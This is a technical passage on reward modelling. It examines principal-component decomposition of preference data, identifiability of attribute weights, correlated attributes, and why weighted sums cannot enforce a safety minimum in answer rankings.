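Another method looks for the main ways responses differ. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the list of numbers that a reward model computes for each response just before its final score. For each of 550,000 pairs, it subtracts the rejected response's numbers from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the one at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction can score a response, and a few examples of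 a new preference determine how to weight the directions.

They tested 100 such directions on RewardBench, using 15 examples per category, and on a set covering attributes such as humour or scientific rigour, using five. The table shows accuracy in percent and, for random directions, includes only the better of two kinds.

| Test and source of the features | One trained score | Random directions | Principal components |
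|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute test, 2B reward model | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Attribute test, 8B reward model | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| RewardBench, 2B reward model | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| RewardBench, 8B reward model | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |

Random directions are a fairer baseline than a single score, which can't adapt to the examples. For the smaller model, random directions achieve most of the gain over a single score, so the gain comes largely from adapting to the examples at all. The principal components still did better than random directions in every row.

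However, the components contain little information about what people prefer. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair only reverses the sign of their difference, which doesn't affect how much the differences vary along each direction. Apart from a correction for the average difference, the method would find the same directions if the choices were random. The information about preferences must come mainly from the reward model that supplied the features and from the few examples that set the weights. A direction can also rank first because responses differ a lot along it, even if people hardly care about it.

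### Do the recovered directions have a meaning?

A factor model can predict choices well without any of its hidden scores corresponding to an attribute. Suppose one person's reward is 0.6 × accuracy + 0.2 × tone. The following formula gives exactly the same reward:

0.4 × (accuracy + tone) + 0.2 × (accuracy − tone)

The first hidden score is now a mixture of both attributes, and the second is the difference between them. We can rewrite everybody else's weights in the same way, so we can't tell which version is right, however many comparisons we collect. Principal component analysis picks one version by requiring the directions to be at right angles, but we have no reason to expect that of human values.

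Luo and colleagues found that, with the smaller reward model, one direction did best on both humour and user-friendliness, and another on both storytelling and creative language. With the larger model, one direction did best on both humour and creative language, while storytelling and user-friendliness each had a separate best direction, so the groupings changed with the model that supplied the features. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine the directions by hand to see what each one represents.

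Wojtowicz and colleagues name their directions from the start, so a person can at least dispute them. But a direction may also measure attributes other than the one it is named for. A developer could test this by rewriting answers to change only their tone, then checking whether only the tone score changes.

### Attributes that vary together

If every answer in a dataset is as kind as it is clear, comparisons can't separate the weight people give to clarity from the weight they give to tone. Weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) all predict the same choices, because only the sum of the last two weights, for clarity and tone, matters. Their predictions differ once a clear but cold answer appears. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would a factor model, which would treat the two attributes as one.

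According to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), measuring the causal effect of one feature, such as length, on preferences when the others are held constant requires data with enough overlap between combinations of features. The result is an average over a mix of the other features that the analyst chooses. For example, if kindness helps correct answers but makes dangerous ones more persuasive, its average effect depends on how many dangerous answers the mix contains.

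Attributes often partly overlap. In Luo and colleagues' attribute test, the weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and for creative language. On a measure where 1 means fully independent, Wojtowicz and colleagues' attributes scored 0.54 for language-model responses and between 0.84 and 0.90 in the other areas. Conjoint analysis avoids the problem by creating the missing combinations of attributes. Researchers using swing weighting can also ask about a clear but cold answer that nobody has written, but the reply is then a guess.

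### Where a weighted sum fails

Some preferences don't fit any set of weights. Suppose three answers have average scores for accuracy and tone of (5, 1), (1, 5) and (2.8, 2.8). Someone who can't accept an answer that is terrible in any respect prefers the third. If the weights sum to 1, the third answer beats the first only if the weight on accuracy is below 0.45, and beats the second only if that weight is above 0.55. These two choices therefore rule out a weighted sum.

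A safety minimum is a more serious case. Suppose a developer decides that an answer scoring below 3 on accuracy must always lose to one scoring 3 or more, however clear and kind it is. Then (3, 1, 1) has to beat (2, 5, 5), which requires an accuracy weight above 0.8. But at a weight of 0.85, with the rest divided equally, (4, 1, 1) also beats (3, 5, 5), by 3.55 to 3.30, although both answers meet the minimum and many people would prefer the second. A weight large enough to enforce the minimum makes clarity and tone almost irrelevant even when comparing acceptable answers.

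The simplest solution is to discard answers below the minimum and apply ordinary weights to the rest. This is stricter than Safe RLHF's limit on average harm. The developer could also keep adding up values but make the step from 2 to 3 in accuracy worth more than all possible improvements in clarity and tone combined. Either way, someone has to set the minimum, and accuracy scores near it have to be reliable.

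Swing weighting can help find such a minimum if the developer splits the range, asking separately what it is worth to raise accuracy from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5 rather than asking once about 1 to 5. If an annotator says that no gain in clarity or tone would make up for losing the step from 1 to 3, they have described a minimum, and the developer shouldn't convert that answer into a weight.
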